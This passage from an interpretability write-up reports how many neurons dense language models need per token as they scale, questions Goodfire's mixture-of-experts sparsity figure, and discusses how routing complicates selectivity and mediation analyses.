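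Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which are models without separate experts:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
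|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A percentage limit is stricter for larger models because their loss is lower. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 if the loss is 3, but 0.058 if it is 2. This may explain some of the increase, but it seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

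The results concern how many neurons a model needs, not what each one means, so they are compatible with Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main function. A network could use 286,000 neurons on every token, each with a clear meaning. But the results make it less plausible that neurons with clear meanings will make a whole prediction easy to understand. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% estimate.

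The neuron counts for Gemma 3 (tens or hundreds of thousands) and for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B (about 200) differ so much because the experiments measured different things. In the Gemma 3 experiment, inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and required predictions on ordinary text to stay almost unchanged. For Llama, Arora and colleagues set the other neurons to their means and measured one choice between two verb forms. A mediation claim concerns a narrow contrast like that choice, so the Gemma 3 counts are not evidence that hundreds of thousands of neurons mediate each behaviour.

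inneratom-ai also questions how well the 92.2% represents Goodfire's own model. That experiment kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but left alone another expert that is active on every token. Counting that shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12%. This is still a small minority, but it is half as many again as the 7.8% that Goodfire's figure implies.

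The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the strongest activations of an expert's neurons fell on only a few distinct tokens, but those neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

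Routing also complicates mediation. If changing "nurse" to "man" leads the router to choose different experts, a neuron in one of them may have an activation on only one of the two texts. The natural choice is to set it to zero on the other text, because an unused expert adds nothing. But patching the neuron then includes part of the router's decision, so the indirect effect combines the neuron's effect with the router's. To separate them, a researcher would have to swap the neuron's activation while holding the choice of experts fixed, then change that choice alone.
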